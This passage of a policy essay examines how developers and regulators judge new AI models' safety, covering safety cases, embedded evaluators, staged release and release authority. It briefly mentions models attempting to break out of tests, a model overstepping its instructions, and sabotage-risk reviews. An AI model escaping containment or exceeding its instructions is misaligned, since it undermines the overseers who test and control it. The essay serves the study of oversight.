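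A developer can sensibly carry a model's record over to the next model for the kinds of task that both do, provided it checks that the new model has not become worse at them. But an old model that could work alone for only an hour has no record of working alone for a week. Its failure to break out of a test is also little evidence about a successor that is much better at hacking. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve most at handling tasks without human help, where its predecessor's record would have been least informative.

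In the worst-case model for reactor protection software, even perfect test results could not justify a lower failure rate for the new system than the one accepted for the old system. When a new AI model has an ability that the old one lacked, there is no accepted failure rate to start from.

More use can also cancel out an improvement. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it twice as many tasks, the number of incidents stays the same. Regulators of aircraft and reactors can usually predict how many units will be in service, but an AI developer can make a model available to millions of users within days.

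### Proposals for better evidence

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers produce a safety case before training continues, not only before release. That summer's incidents support the proposal because they occurred during tests and experiments. OpenAI had already paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements.

Nobody can describe the behaviour of a model that has not finished training. Lee and colleagues write that developers generally discover an AI system's capabilities after training, whereas engineers specify an aircraft's functions in advance. An early safety case would therefore have to concentrate on containment and on the signs that should make the developer stop. It would have to cover an experiment rather than a product, which is a more modest and achievable task.

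In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and see results that the developer left out of its system card. METR's recent work shows both the need for such access and the obstacles to it. METR had ten days to evaluate Opus 5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. Earlier, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and a revised version three weeks later. That was closer to a proper review because METR could examine Anthropic's reasoning about the risk as well as the model.

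Evaluators who work inside a company may not be independent of it. Some of the reviewers who missed the gap in Boeing's battery assessment were Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA. An embedded evaluator would be more independent than they were if someone other than the company paid the salary and the company could delete only genuine secrets from the findings.

Releasing a model in stages reduces the harm if a judgement about its safety is wrong. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*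 (2026) reports that paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", while a small group of trusted testers kept exclusive access to its strongest hacking capabilities.

A stage of a few days can reveal common faults but not rare ones, and it leaves engineers little time to correct what they find. The restriction on hacking lasts longer and is probably more valuable, but it protects mainly against people who would misuse the model, and less against a model that oversteps its instructions while working for someone trustworthy.

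Clymer and colleagues suggested in *Safety Cases* (2024) that a separate team write a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous, for the reviewer to read alongside the developer's safety case. For Opus 5.5, that team might have started with the model's low rate of refusing malicious requests and with the chain of uncertain verdicts behind the CB-2 decision. The developer would then have had to answer in detail. The team would need nearly the same access as the developer, and few people have the necessary knowledge. It might also exaggerate the danger, but the developer is tempted to understate it, and at present usually nobody has the job of arguing against the developer.

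In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. California later adopted SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must disclose in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports.

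An annual audit could usefully check whether a company does what its framework promises, including whether it ran the tests it described and recorded the failures. But it could not keep up with models that appear every few weeks. Confirming that a company followed its procedure also does not show that the tests predict a model's behaviour. Civil aviation faces the same limit when it relies on process to assure software.

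### Who can refuse a release

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in August about how much caution the evidence required. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies' models differed or only their standards, and few of the bodies that might have settled the question had the power to do so.

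| Body | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can withhold the model | Can restrict or withdraw it |
| METR and other invited evaluators | Test what the developer lets them test, but cannot refuse | Can publish findings within the terms they agreed |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Tests by agreement, but cannot refuse | Can publish findings |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Receive the developer's report, but do not have to approve the model | Can demand information, impose fines and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall the model |
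| California | Requires a published report, but does not approve the model | Receives reports of serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek fines |

The Commission is the only public body in the table that can order a model off the market, and it would normally do so after people had started to use it. Before then, the developer decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes refuse to release a model, at a real commercial cost, but not how often developers release models that a stricter reviewer would have stopped.

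Even a regulator with the power to refuse a release would not have prevented incidents that happened during testing. California's law provides limited oversight of this period by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It does not require the state to approve that use.
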